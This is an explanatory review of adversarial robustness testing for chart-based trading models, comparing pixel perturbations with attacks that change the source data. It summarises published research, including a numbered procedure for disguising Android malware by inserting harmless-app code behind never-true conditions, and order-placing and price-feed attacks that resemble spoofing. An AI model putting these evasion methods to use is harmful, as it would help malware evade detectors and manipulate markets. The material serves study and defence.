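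They also measured the angle between each FGSM change and the nearest direction at right angles to the circle. The angle was below 10° for 88% of the changes at codimension 1, 97% at 10, 96% at 100 and 93% at 500. These percentages are weaker evidence than the fall in robustness as the codimension grows. At codimension 500, nearly any random direction would also be within 10° of one at right angles to the circle. At codimension 1, the only direction at right angles to the circle runs along its radius, which is also the shortest way to the other class.

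Codimension alone does not determine whether a classifier is fooled, either. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, correctly classified almost all of the altered points that the researchers had made to fool the networks.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, disagree with Melamed and colleagues about the cause of the vulnerability. They show that once training converges, the starting weights no longer have an effect, and perfectly flat data leave no gradient in the unused directions. They argue instead that the examples in each group of similar examples share a small offset in the extra dimensions. The offset is irrelevant to the signal, but training turns it into a cue for the label. As the number of extra dimensions grows, the change per pixel needed to fool the model shrinks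 towards zero. In their simulations, smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly.

The choice between these accounts matters to someone who wants to fix the model. But both support the same interpretation of a pixel test, because under either account a model can generalise well to new data and still respond strongly to changes that do not occur in such data.

Others look for the cause in ordinary mistakes. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a bound for a simple high-dimensional dataset that links any model's error rate to the average distance to the nearest error. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe that dataset as two concentric 499-dimensional spheres in 500-dimensional space, so only one dimension lies off the surface at each point. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples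 in Machine Learning* (2021) reports that Stutz and colleagues likewise regard attacks that stay on the manifold as generalisation errors.

The error rate can't be the main explanation for the gap between the two gold networks. ResNet-18 and Lite-CNN were about equally accurate on the unaltered indicator images, but only ResNet-18's accuracy collapsed at the smallest perturbation budget.

### Do more pixels make a model weaker?

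The resolution someone chooses for a chart may affect the test. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain why with a single neuron that takes all d pixels as input. Engineers usually initialize its weights at a typical size of 1/√d so that the output doesn't grow with the number of inputs. If each pixel can change by up to a fixed amount, the largest possible change in the output is proportional to the sum of the d weights' sizes, and therefore to √d. An image four times as wide and high has 16 times as many pixels, so the largest possible change is four times as large.

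Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth holds at the start of training for many common network designs, though not for residual networks such as ResNet-18. To test whether it persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 × 32 pixels to up to 256 × 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. Accuracy stayed the same, while the gradients of normally trained networks grew in line with √d. The perturbation budget in this experiment was 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of a grey level.

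Haldar and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. By one estimate, the images varied in only 21 to 23 dimensions at every size. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but PGD attacks harmed them more at higher resolutions. In another experiment, Haldar and colleagues put a plain grey border around handwritten digits. The network became easier to fool as the border grew wider, even though the border carried no information.

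Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object to proofs that larger images make fragile models inevitable, including those by Gilmer's and Shafahi's groups. They argue that these proofs assume data that spread fairly evenly over all the input dimensions. In real images, however, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and more so at higher resolution.

Enlarging an image doesn't have to make a model more fragile. If each pixel of a digit becomes a 4 × 4 block, a model can first average each block, which recovers the original digit exactly. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no block average does either, so this model is at least as robust on the large image as the original model was on the small one. Ordinary training doesn't produce this solution, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training on PGD-altered images comes close to it. When that training was strong enough, networks at all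 four image sizes reached the same balance of accuracy and robustness.

When photographs were originally large, so that the extra pixels held real detail, PGD training gave better results at full resolution than on shrunken copies. An indicator grid of 225 numbers drawn on 65,536 pixels is much more like the enlarged photographs.

### What a result supports

A failed test most directly shows that the output depends on pixel patterns that carry no content. For the indicator image, a tester can isolate these patterns by subtracting each block's average change from the perturbation before adding it to the image. No table of indicators could produce the remaining pattern, so if it still reverses the forecast, the model is responding to texture inside blocks that are always uniform in the training data. Without this step, a PGD perturbation mixes such texture with shifts of whole blocks, which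 do carry content.

A pixel test can also compare two networks, or two ways of drawing the same data, as long as the rest of the protocol stays the same. The image size must match because of the √d effect, and the training recipe must match because starting weights and weight decay alter the result. Ma compares a pretrained ResNet-18 with a small network trained from scratch, so the two differ in both design and starting weights. Determining which of these makes ResNet-18 fragile would require training it from random weights as well.

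Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the loss, and with it the measured damage, without changing any classification. Comparisons of loss therefore need more care than comparisons of accuracy or MCC, which this rescaling doesn't affect.

The test can't show which concept a model uses. Take any model f for the indicator image, and choose a pattern p of +1s and −1s that cancel within every block (leave out one pixel where the count is odd). Now define a second model:

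$$f'(x) = f(x) + m\sum_i p_i\,x_i$$

The added sum is exactly zero on every image the renderer can draw, so the two models give the same forecast for every possible price history. However, the added term can move the output of f′ by about 257m inside a pixel ball with a budget of one grey level. The two models' pixel-test scores can therefore be far apart, even though f′ has learned everything f has about momentum or moving averages.

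For the same reason, neither a good nor a poor score shows whether the model will respond correctly when prices change.

### Do perturbations show that a model sees like a trader?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner*, draw a much stronger conclusion from an attack, that their network perceives candlesticks much as a human trader does. Traders draw each period's prices as a "candlestick", a bar with a thick body between the open and the close, and name certain sequences. A "morning star", for example, is a tall black candle in a falling market, then a small one and then a tall white one. Chen and colleagues trained the network to recognise eight such patterns in one-minute euro–dollar prices, drawn as Gramian angular fields of ten candles, and it was 90.0% accurate. They then attacked 1,500 examples of each pattern.

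The attack multiplies each entry on the main diagonal of the Gramian field by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, computes the price series that the new diagonal implies, and redraws the whole field. It tries this up to 150 times, returning to the original every ten rounds. Every altered image is therefore a proper Gramian field, so this is not a pixel-ball test. On average, 64% of the attacks changed the network's classification, ranging from 40% to 88% across the eight patterns.

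Chen and colleagues reason that if attacks on the diagonal usually succeed, the network must rely on the region where a person would look. But the diagonal contains the entire series. If x_i is the rescaled price of candle i, its diagonal entry is

$$\cos(2\phi_i) = 2x_i^2 - 1$$

Since the prices lie between 0 and 1, anyone can recover them from the diagonal and compute every other entry. An attack on the diagonal changes the whole image and potentially all ten candles, so its success can't show that the diagonal matters more than the rest. It also can't show that the network relies on the last three candles, which form the named pattern, and treats the first seven as the trend. A fair test would make equal-sized changes to the last three in one run and the first seven in another, then compare the success rates.

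In the published examples of altered morning stars, the eighth and last candles have become so small that the pattern disappears. In the altered evening stars, the ninth candle is too big and the last too small for the pattern's rules. The network's changed classifications were therefore correct in all four examples. This fits the view that the network follows the traders' rules, but it also means that the 64% mixes correct responses with errors. Applying the rules to every altered series would separate the two. Chen and colleagues also did not ask traders to look at the altered charts, which any comparison with human perception would require.

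A network with 90% accuracy on patterns that follow fixed rules must track those rules to some extent. The attack adds little to what the accuracy already showed.

### Models that ignore too much

A model that always gives the same answer passes every pixel test, because its gradient is zero. Ma includes such a baseline, which always forecasts the more common direction in the training data. Its MCC is 0 by convention, with or without an attack. When PGD changes both gold images by up to one grey level, this baseline scores higher than every two-image model in the earlier table.

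The problem also affects capable models. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell altered handwritten digits to fool a nearest-neighbour classifier, then tested them on the network that Mądry's group had hardened with PGD training. They judge that most people would read one of the altered digits as an 8, but the hardened network still classified it as a 0, with a confidence of 0.91. A standard robustness test would count that as a success because the answer did not change. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that it is as much of an error as misclassifying an ordinary adversarial example.

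Such cases arise when the pixel ball is large enough to include images with a different meaning. The budgets in the gold tests are far too small for that, so the tests cannot show whether a network responds to a change in meaning. Moving a closing price by several rows erases one tick and draws another, which changes those pixels by many grey levels and takes the image outside the ball. A network that ignored the closing price entirely would therefore score no worse on the test.

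Training for robustness can push a model in this direction. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that stronger PGD training reduced accuracy only slightly at first, but beyond a certain point accuracy fell quickly. Reports of a robustness score therefore need to include the model's accuracy without an attack and its results on a set of changes to which it *should* respond. For a chart, those could be windows that differ only in the last day's closing price.

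### Measuring what a chart network responds to

Comparing a network's output with measurable features of the charts is a more direct way to learn what the network uses. Dixon and Zeng (2024) did this in *How does Convolutional Neural Network (CNN) predict stock returns?* for a type of chart network that Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023. They trained it on US stock charts from 1993 to 2000 and applied it to charts from 2001 to 2019. The network estimates the probability that a stock's price will rise over the next week, month or quarter. Its five-day charts are only 32 × 15 pixels.

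Dixon and Zeng first sorted the stocks by predicted probability and averaged the chart images in the highest and lowest tenths, pixel by pixel. The last day's close was almost always at the very bottom of the chart for the stocks that the network rated most likely to rise, and at the top for those it rated least likely.

They then turned what they saw into numbers:

- the stock's return over the five days of the chart
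- the last close compared with the average of the four earlier closes
- the last day's volume, compared in the same way
- the gap between the close and the low on the last day, compared with the average gap on earlier days

Together, these four measures explain 31% of the variation in the predicted probability of a rise over the next week and 24% for the next month. Taken separately, the relative last close explains 16% of the weekly variation, the close–low gap 15%, the past return 8% and the volume 6%. These add up to more than 31% because the measures overlap. Nine further measures of level, slope and curvature add almost nothing to the weekly figure.

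These figures show which prices on real charts go with the forecast and in which direction, which no pixel test does. But they are correlations, and they leave more than two thirds of the variation in the weekly forecasts unexplained. The network may combine the same prices in ways that a linear regression misses, or it may use something else. Dixon and Zeng point out that their averaged images show patterns in the portfolios that the forecasts produce, rather than what the network has learned internally.

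A low last close usually comes with a poor five-day return, so a network that used only one of them would still appear to respond to both. An experiment could separate the two by changing the last close in the price data, adjusting the first day's prices to keep the five-day return the same, redrawing the chart and recording how the predicted probability changes.

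## Could any source data have produced the perturbed image?

A chart redrawn from altered prices is always one that some price history could have produced. An image altered pixel by pixel may not be. Let A(z) be the set of source data that an attacker who starts from z can bring about. The reachable images are then

$$\text{Reach}(z) = \{\,R(z') : z' \in A(z)\,\}$$

A perturbed image can fall outside this set because the renderer would not draw it from any source data, or because it would do so only from data the attacker could not produce, such as a gold price that doubles overnight. A little algebra is often enough to check the first case, since it depends only on the renderer. Checking the second requires a description of the attacker, which is much harder to write down.

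### From the image back to the data

A pixel attack produces an image x′, but an attacker who controls only the source data needs a z′ with R(z′) = x′. Security researchers call finding z′ the *inverse feature-mapping problem*. Its difficulty depends on the mapping. If the mapping can be inverted, as it nearly can when a program's bytes are drawn as pixels, the attacker can recover z′ directly from x′. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two harder cases. If the mapping is differentiable but not invertible, the attacker can pass the gradient back through it to the source data, which gives the vector Jᵀg from the previous section. If the mapping is neither invertible nor differentiable, the attacker has to change z, run the mapping again and check the result.

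That last kind of search can be large. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2023) tests attacks on models that judge whether two pieces of machine code come from the same source code. One attack inserts instructions one at a time into branches that never run, usually keeping whichever instruction helps most. A common family of processors has 3,684 instruction variants, too many to try at every step, so a refined version favours instructions similar to those that have already worked. The best attacks on three models made them mistake a function for a different, chosen one in 37%, 60% and 83% of cases.

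A change to z also tends to alter more than the attacker wanted. Adding a function call to a program, for example, means adding valid arguments and the libraries the call needs. If δ is the intended change to the features, the result is

$$R(z') = x + \delta + \eta$$

Pierazzi and colleagues call η the *side-effect features*. They compare it to a projection, in which the attacker first finds the ideal x + δ and then moves to a point that a real object can occupy. Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can help or hurt the attack. But if δ was already the most effective change under the feature constraints, side effects can't improve on it.

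The four conditions on source-data changes, introduced earlier, determine which points a real object can occupy. Each needs its own kind of check:

- For available transformations, the tester lists what the attacker can do, such as adding code but not removing any.
- For preserved meaning, the tester runs the original and the altered object through the same tests. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so the guarantee is only as good as the tests.
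- Plausibility usually requires a person to inspect the object.
- For robustness to preprocessing, the tester applies the expected clean-up steps and checks that they leave the altered object unchanged.

For a price chart, these conditions would cover which prices a trader can move, whether the altered history still justifies the same forecast, whether an analyst would find the changes odd, and whether the data supplier's error filter would remove them.

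Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems relating attacks on source data to attacks on features. First, an attack on the source data exists only if there is also an attack on the features that satisfies the feature constraints implied by the source constraints. Second, a feature attack is enough if the attacker knows how to produce every allowed feature change in a real object. They give images as an example, because an attacker can set each pixel independently. That is true of someone who edits an image file, but not of someone who can edit only the data behind it.

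### Moving harmless code into malware

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their account on Android apps. They attacked DREBIN, a detector that doesn't use images. It turns an app into a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a permission or contains a web address, and gives each feature a weight. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker must change more features. Their attacker knew the features and all the weights.

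The attack works as follows:

1. Pick the 500 features that count most towards a "harmless" verdict.
2. For each feature, find harmless apps that have it and cut out the relevant code along with everything that code depends on. Keep up to five such pieces per feature.
3. Insert each piece into a nearly empty app to see which features it really brings, side effects included. Discard it if its overall effect is to look malicious.
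4. For a given malicious app, choose the pieces that lower its score the most until the detector should accept it.
5. Insert the chosen pieces behind a condition that is always false but hard for an analysis tool to recognise as such, so that the new code never runs.

The data contained 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. The attack tried to disguise only the detected apps, and every disguised app evaded its detector. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds.

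The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-moving tool crashed. Against DREBIN, the tool finished without errors on 89.5% of apps when the aim was just to evade detection, and on 85% when the aim was to be classified as harmless by a comfortable margin. Against Sec-SVM, the figures were 80.4% and 73.3%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the crashes to bugs in a research prototype, not to any limit in principle. An attacker with only that prototype would have failed on those apps, so the practical success rates were between 73% and 90%.

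Those rates also assume that the disguised apps still do their harm. Pierazzi and colleagues relied on the inserted code never running, and they installed and ran each app on an emulator as a "smoke test". Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, argue that such tests are far too weak because malicious code often runs in the background without visible signs. In one case they describe, inserting code to add one web address brought in the whole class that contained it and an unrelated telephone-management class. They rate the share of working apps from the 2019 attack as low and call most attacks of this kind impractical. *REPLICANT* (2026), by contrast, describes moving code out of harmless apps as the most established way to satisfy the constraints on Android.

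Scano and colleagues object that an app can install and open even though the part that steals passwords has stopped working. They have a rival method to promote, but the objection doesn't depend on it. In their own attack, they make smaller changes and compare detailed records of what the app does before and after. They report high evasion rates and about half as many detections by commercial scanners. So the reachable set does contain evasive apps, but the earlier experiment may have included some broken apps in its count.

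Rendered images are easier to analyse in one respect, because a renderer is a short, known program and one can often specify exactly which images it can draw. The next three calculations do this for simplified renderers. They are illustrations that depend on the assumptions stated in each, and nobody has measured these quantities on the gold models.

### An indicator grid

Any indicator image that Ma's renderer can draw consists of 225 uniform blocks of about 17 × 17 pixels, one for each entry in the table. A pixel attack that moves every pixel one grey level up or down has 2^65,536 possible patterns, of which 2^225 keep every block uniform. These counts ignore the limits on pixels that are already black or white.

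To estimate how much harm the block patterns can do, assume that the loss is linear over such small changes and that the pixel gradients are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In a block of n pixels, a pixel attack chooses each sign separately and gains ε times the sum of the |g_i|. A change to the table has to shift the whole block, so it gains ε times the absolute value of the sum, in which most of the gradients cancel. The ratio of the two average gains is

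$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big|\sum_i g_i\big|}{\mathbb{E}\,\sum_i |g_i|} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}}{n\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{1}{17}$$

The previous section's figures of 12m and 257m give a ratio of about 1/21 because they were calculated for gradients of equal size with random signs. Neither condition is likely to hold in a trained network, where neighbouring gradients may well be related. If the gradients within each block all had the same sign, the ratio would be 1, and if they cancelled exactly, it would be 0. A tester with the model's weights can measure the ratio by computing the gradients once, summing them within each block, and dividing the total of the absolute block sums by the total of the absolute gradients.

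The result also depends on when the tester imposes the blocks. Averaging a finished pixel attack over each block typically leaves a shift of about 1/17 of a grey level, which disappears when the image is saved in whole levels. Even without rounding, the averaged attack would keep only 1/291 of the pixel attack's gain on average, compared with 1/17 for a search that treats each block as a single number from the start. A tester who only averages pixel attacks afterwards could therefore conclude that data changes are harmless when a search over blocks would find harmful ones.

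The figure of 1/17 still overstates what the attacker can change, because it treats all 225 entries as free to vary. The renderer rescales each row, so small data changes can't alter that row's black and white blocks, and only 195 entries can vary.

The rows also share the same prices. Two of Ma's indicators are the relative strength index (RSI) and the Chande momentum oscillator (CMO), both over 14 days. If G is the average gain and L the average loss, then

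$$\text{RSI} = \frac{100\,G}{G+L}, \qquad \text{CMO} = \frac{100\,(G-L)}{G+L} = 2\,\text{RSI} - 100$$

Rescaling a row removes both the factor of 2 and the offset of 100. If the software computes its averages the same way for both indicators, no price history could produce an image in which the two rows differ. Some programs average differently for the two, in which case the rows would be similar but not identical.

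Some reachable images lie within a budget of one grey level, but only a few, because the indicators are computed from the same prices. Suppose the 15-day average price covers a range of 10 yuan within the window. One grey level in its row is then about 0.04 yuan, so the last closing price must change by 0.59 yuan to move the row's last entry by one level. Williams %R, another of the indicators, shows where the close lies within the past 14 days' range. If that range is 20 yuan and the indicator's row spans 80 percentage points, the same price change moves its last entry by about nine levels, well over the budget. A price change small enough to keep Williams %R within one level moves the average by about a tenth of a level, which is usually too small to change the pixel after rounding.

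### A hard-edged price chart

The price chart is a more extreme case. If the renderer uses only three levels (0 for the black background, 128 for the grey fill and 255 for white lines) and doesn't smooth edges, two different charts must differ by at least 127 levels in some pixel. A pixel ball with a budget below 127 levels therefore contains only one chart that the renderer can draw, the original.

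Suppose the 192 rows of the price panel cover 38.40 yuan, or 0.20 yuan per row. If the close rises by 0.05 yuan, its tick may stay where it is. But if the close was near the edge of a row, a rise of 0.01 yuan can move the tick up a row. Some black pixels then turn white, a change of 255 levels, or 255 times a budget of 1/255. If the renderer fits its scale to the highest and lowest prices in the window, a new high can move every bar.

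The pixel ball is therefore a poor guide to which charts are similar. It excludes a chart whose closing price differs by 0.01 yuan but includes a vast number of images that no prices could produce. At every budget in Ma's main tests, a pixel attack on such a chart finds only images that no prices could produce.

This changes if the renderer uses *anti-aliasing*, which colours a pixel according to how much of it a line covers. A tick that moves by a tenth of a row then makes some pixels a tenth lighter and others a tenth darker. The image varies continuously with the price, but real prices move in steps. If the smallest step is 0.01 yuan and a row covers 0.20 yuan, one step moves the tick by a twentieth of a row, which changes pixels by about 13 grey levels. A one-level ball would contain such a step only if each row covered at least 2.55 yuan. Traded volumes are usually large numbers that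 can change by very small fractions, so anti-aliased volume bars would more easily produce other reachable charts inside the ball.

### A Gramian angular field

If φ_i is the angle that stands for the i-th price, the formula for the cosine of a sum splits a Gramian angular field into two parts:

$$\cos(\phi_i + \phi_j) = \cos\phi_i\cos\phi_j - \sin\phi_i\sin\phi_j$$

Each part is a column of numbers multiplied by the same numbers written as a row, which gives a matrix of rank 1. The *rank* of a matrix is its number of independent rows, and the other rows are combinations of these. The sum of two rank-1 matrices has rank at most 2, so a field drawn from 15 prices has 225 entries but at most two independent rows.

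Take three rescaled prices of 1, 0.5 and 0, whose angles are 0°, 60° and 90°. The field is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 & -0.866 \\ 0 & -0.866 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is zero, as for any 3 × 3 matrix of rank 2. Changing the two corner entries from 0 to 0.1, or about 13 grey levels, makes the determinant −0.08 and the rank 3, so no three prices could have produced the picture. Random noise with a continuous distribution, added independently to each pixel, has the same effect with probability 1. It also breaks the symmetry between entry (i, j) and entry (j, i).

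An image can have rank 2 without being a Gramian field. Multiplying every entry of a field by 0.9 keeps the rank, but the squared sine and cosine of each angle would no longer sum to 1. A better check is to recover the prices from the diagonal, redraw the field and compare it with the perturbed image. This works when the prices lie between 0 and 1, because the diagonal then determines the whole image. The comparison has to allow for rounding, since saving a genuine field in 256 grey levels changes its entries slightly and can raise its rank. The field changes smoothly as the prices move, unlike a hard-edged chart, so even a small perturbation ball can contain other genuine fields if the prices come in fine enough steps.

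Spectrograms have a similar constraint because their time windows overlap. Suppose each column of the image shows 513 frequency strengths computed from 1,024 sound samples, and the window moves 256 samples between columns. Each sample then contributes to four columns, and each new column adds 513 numbers to the image but only 256 samples to the sound. Because the image has about twice as many numbers as the recording, most edited spectrograms match no sound. Someone who edits one column and converts the result back into audio gets a recording whose spectrogram differs from the edited one.

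### Do these limits protect a model?

Evidence from other kinds of data suggests that the limits make attacks harder without ruling them out. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) studied detectors of network intrusions and fraudulent websites, whose input data follow rules. In network records, for example, only TCP connections can carry TCP flags. The researchers had no program to read these rules from, so they inferred them from data by starting with every possible rule and deleting each one that a real record broke. Up to 82% of the altered records from standard attack methods broke the remaining rules.

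Sheatsley and colleagues then repaired the violations by changing further features until the record obeyed the rules or the attacker's budget ran out. Enforcing the rules raised the models' accuracy under attack by up to 34%. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker the loosest rules that could be learned, so the true limits might protect a model more. But a learned rule may reflect a gap in the data and forbid something a real attacker could do.

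A year earlier, however, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2020) found in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* that attacks remained possible even when limited to five randomly chosen features, and wrote that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust. The two results are compatible, because a rule can block most attacks and still leave one that works. A perturbation of a quarter of a grey level leaves Ma's ResNet-18 with almost no correct forecasts. Removing 16/17 of the attack's effect on a rendered image would not protect such a model if the remaining 1/17 were enough to reverse its answers.

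### The rule of inclusion

The relation between a pixel test and a source-data attack follows from which set contains which. Let S and T be two sets of altered images around the same original, with S inside T. The worst image in S is also in T, so

$$\max_{x' \in S} L\big(f(x'),y\big) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in T} L\big(f(x'),y\big)$$

The *rule of inclusion* is that a certificate ruling out successful attacks in a set of images T also rules them out in every subset of T, and a successful attack in a set S also succeeds in every set that contains S. A certificate for a subset may not cover the larger set, and an attack in the larger set may use an image outside the subset. The rule applies only if the model and the attacker's goal stay the same. A certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows about the model.

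The first theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues is a case of this rule. Their feature constraints follow from the source constraints, so every real object satisfies them, and the set of points they allow contains the reachable set. A pixel budget doesn't follow from the source data. People choose it because small changes are hard to see, but changing a price or a line of code can alter the image by more than the budget allows.

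For most rendered images, the pixel ball and the reachable set overlap, but neither contains the other. A certificate for the ball therefore covers only the reachable images inside it, and for the hard-edged chart the only such image is the original. An attack found in the ball counts against a source-data threat model only if the renderer could draw that image from data the attacker could supply.

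Sec-SVM's designers measured its robustness by how many features an attacker had to change to evade it, which on average is more than 50. Pierazzi and colleagues made that many changes, but the disguised apps mostly stayed within the range of harmless ones on measures such as size and number of permissions. They concluded that the feature budget had overstated the defence's strength.

One response is to train the model on a wider set of feature changes. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) notes that side effects may prevent robustness gained in feature space from extending to real programs, and it relaxes the side-effect constraint in training. On one dataset, the model kept at least 83% accuracy against 27 attacks. It did worse against an attack that made several versions of each malicious program, each modelled on a different harmless one, and used whichever version evaded detection. A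 proof of robustness for the wider set would cover all reachable programs if the set contains them, but testing against 27 attacks does not provide that proof.

PGD may miss a harmful image in a large ball, even when a search confined to the few images that a renderer can draw might find it. So a model that withstands a pixel attack on 80% of its test images can still have a true robust accuracy below 80% over the images in the ball that the renderer can draw.

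The Android malware contest in *DeepTrust* (2025) scores the two kinds of attack separately. In one track, the attacker changes up to 100 features directly. In the other, the attacker modifies real apps under the same limit, but doesn't know the model or its features. A difference between a detector's two scores therefore reflects both the smaller set of possible changes and the attacker's more limited knowledge.

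## What can an attacker do who controls market data or program files?

A gold trader or a malware author can change the source data, which determine more than the image. The closing price also helps determine which forecast is correct, and a program's bytes determine what it does when it runs.

### Moving one closing price

Suppose gold would close at 500 yuan today and 501 yuan tomorrow, so the correct forecast is "up". A trader buys heavily in the last minutes of today's session and pushes the close to 502.5 yuan.

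If each row of the price chart covers 0.20 yuan, as in the earlier example, the closing tick moves up 12 or 13 rows. The shading between the open and the close changes with it, and a close above the day's earlier high also lengthens the vertical line. The trader's purchases add to the day's volume, so the volume bar grows unless it has already reached its cap. In the indicator image, with the same ranges as before, the last entry rises by about four grey levels for the 15-day average and about 40 for Williams %R. Most of the other indicators also use the closing price.

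The trader therefore changes both images at once, and by much more than one grey level. Ma's attacks on only one image correspond to a fault or an intrusion in the program that draws that image. The late-fusion Lite-CNN's good score under the indicator-only attack is therefore evidence of robustness to such faults and intrusions, but not to manipulation by traders.

The purchase can also change the correct answer. If tomorrow's close stays at 501 yuan, the return becomes (501 − 502.5)/502.5, or about −0.3%, and the correct forecast becomes "down". A model that switches from "up" to "down" is then correct, but a test that keeps the original label counts the switch as a failure.

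Whether the label changes depends on how much of the price rise lasts until the next day. If a fraction p of the rise lasts, tomorrow's close is 501 + 2.5p, which is above 502.5 only when p is greater than 0.6. A tester can't measure p from historical prices, because the purchase never happened, and so has to assume a value and report it.

Under Ma's filter, the benchmark would exclude the day with or without the purchase, because neither of these returns reaches 0.6%. If the closes were 500 and 504 yuan, the return would be 0.8% and the day would count. Raising the first close to 502 yuan would cut the return to 0.4% and remove the day. Raising it to slightly above 507 yuan would bring the day back with the opposite label. An altered close also appears in the charts of 15 consecutive trading days and helps determine the labels of its own day and the previous day.

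### An attacker who places orders

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who, like any trader, can place orders on an exchange but can't edit the data. The models they attacked take numbers rather than charts as input, so the study shows what an attacker can achieve by placing orders but doesn't test a renderer.

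The data come from the *order book*, the exchange's list of open offers to buy and sell. At each moment, the program takes the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices, with the number of shares s_i on offer at each price p_i, and computes their size-weighted average:

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

A model receives 6,000 of these averages, covering one minute, and predicts whether the average will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The three outcomes are about equally common, so random guessing is right about a third of the time. Goldblum and colleagues used Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. They trained on 16 trading days and tested on four.

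In the simulation, the attacker can only add orders for whole numbers of shares at prices already among the best ten, so the average price stays between the lowest and highest of those ten. Each added order stays in the book until a trade occurs at its price. The attacker needs enough capital to pay for every order, up to a limit of $100,000. The average loss on an attack was under $1 before fees, because few orders were filled and prices rose about as often as they fell. A limit on losses would therefore hardly have constrained the attacker.

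The table shows the models' accuracy without an attack, with random orders worth over $2 million, and with orders chosen by following the gradient. The last two columns give the average capital needed and the average size of the added orders relative to the book. The MLP is a network of fully connected layers, and the LSTM is one that processes the series step by step.

| Stock | Model | No attack | Random orders | Chosen orders | Capital | Share of book |
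|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 | 0.4% |
| Ford | MLP | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | 37.3% | 21.8% | $10,340 | under 0.1% |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | 35.0% | 19.5% | $34,513 | 0.6% |
| General Electric | MLP | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 | 0.4% |
| General Electric | LSTM | 35.7% | 33.0% | 20.6% | $12,580 | under 0.1% |
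| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 | 2.5% |
| Nvidia | MLP | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 | under 0.1% |

On Ford, orders equal to 0.4% of the order book made four out of five of the MLP's correct forecasts wrong. Even without an attack, the models were only one to four percentage points better than guessing, so they had little skill to lose, as with the gold models.

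Nvidia was much harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded at about a fifth of the volume. Whole shares therefore move the average in coarse steps, and rounding to them removes much of the change computed from the gradient. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that models for such stocks are probably more robust in general, at least when they use this average. Pixel attacks are subject to similar rounding, to whole grey levels.

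Goldblum and colleagues call the scenario behind this table "entirely unrealistic". Their attacker knows the correct forecast, the model's weights and, when placing the first order, what will happen later in the minute. They therefore also tested a fixed pattern of orders, computed in advance from past data and aimed at one chosen forecast. They counted how often it produced that forecast on inputs from other classes that the model had classified correctly.

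On Ford data, patterns computed on the linear model fooled that model 9.5% of the time, the MLP 23.8% and the LSTM 31.2%. Patterns computed on the MLP fooled the linear model 11.9% of the time, the MLP 36.1% and the LSTM 40.5%. The added orders were about 1% of the order book. The LSTM had seemed fairly robust in the first test but was the easiest to fool with patterns computed on other models, which suggests that its gradients had made the earlier attack less effective.

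Goldblum and colleagues say that a malicious trader with limited knowledge could "possibly" use such attacks. Their simulation replays a recorded market, so other traders never react to the new orders. The attack also treats the correct label as fixed, although that label depends on how the same average moves after the minute ends, and orders still in the book could change it. Attackers would also face a legal obstacle, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 prohibits spoofing in the United States. Spoofing means placing orders to fake supply or demand, often with the intention of cancelling them. Goldblum and colleagues found that their method produced patterns like those of human spoofers, and they warn that computed versions may be harder to detect.

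### An attacker who alters the price feed

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker with quite different access, who changes prices on their way from the broker to the trading program. The attacker could be someone who intercepts one trader's connection, a dishonest broker, or a hacker who has broken into a broker's systems. The real market price doesn't change unless the deceived programs trade enough to move it, so the original label remains correct.

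The study used one-minute prices of companies in the S&P 500 index from September 2017 to February 2018. Each input covers 25 minutes of prices and volumes, which a program condenses into 17 numbers. Three networks (one fully connected, one convolutional and one recurrent) predict whether the price will be higher five minutes later. Their predictions were correct for 65.6% to 68.3% of the test samples, a much higher accuracy than that of the gold models.

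For each stock and network, Nehemya and colleagues computed one small pattern of changes from 120 past samples. They then added it to data from the next six weeks to try to make every forecast "up". The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price. Each week's test set contained 100 rises and 100 falls.

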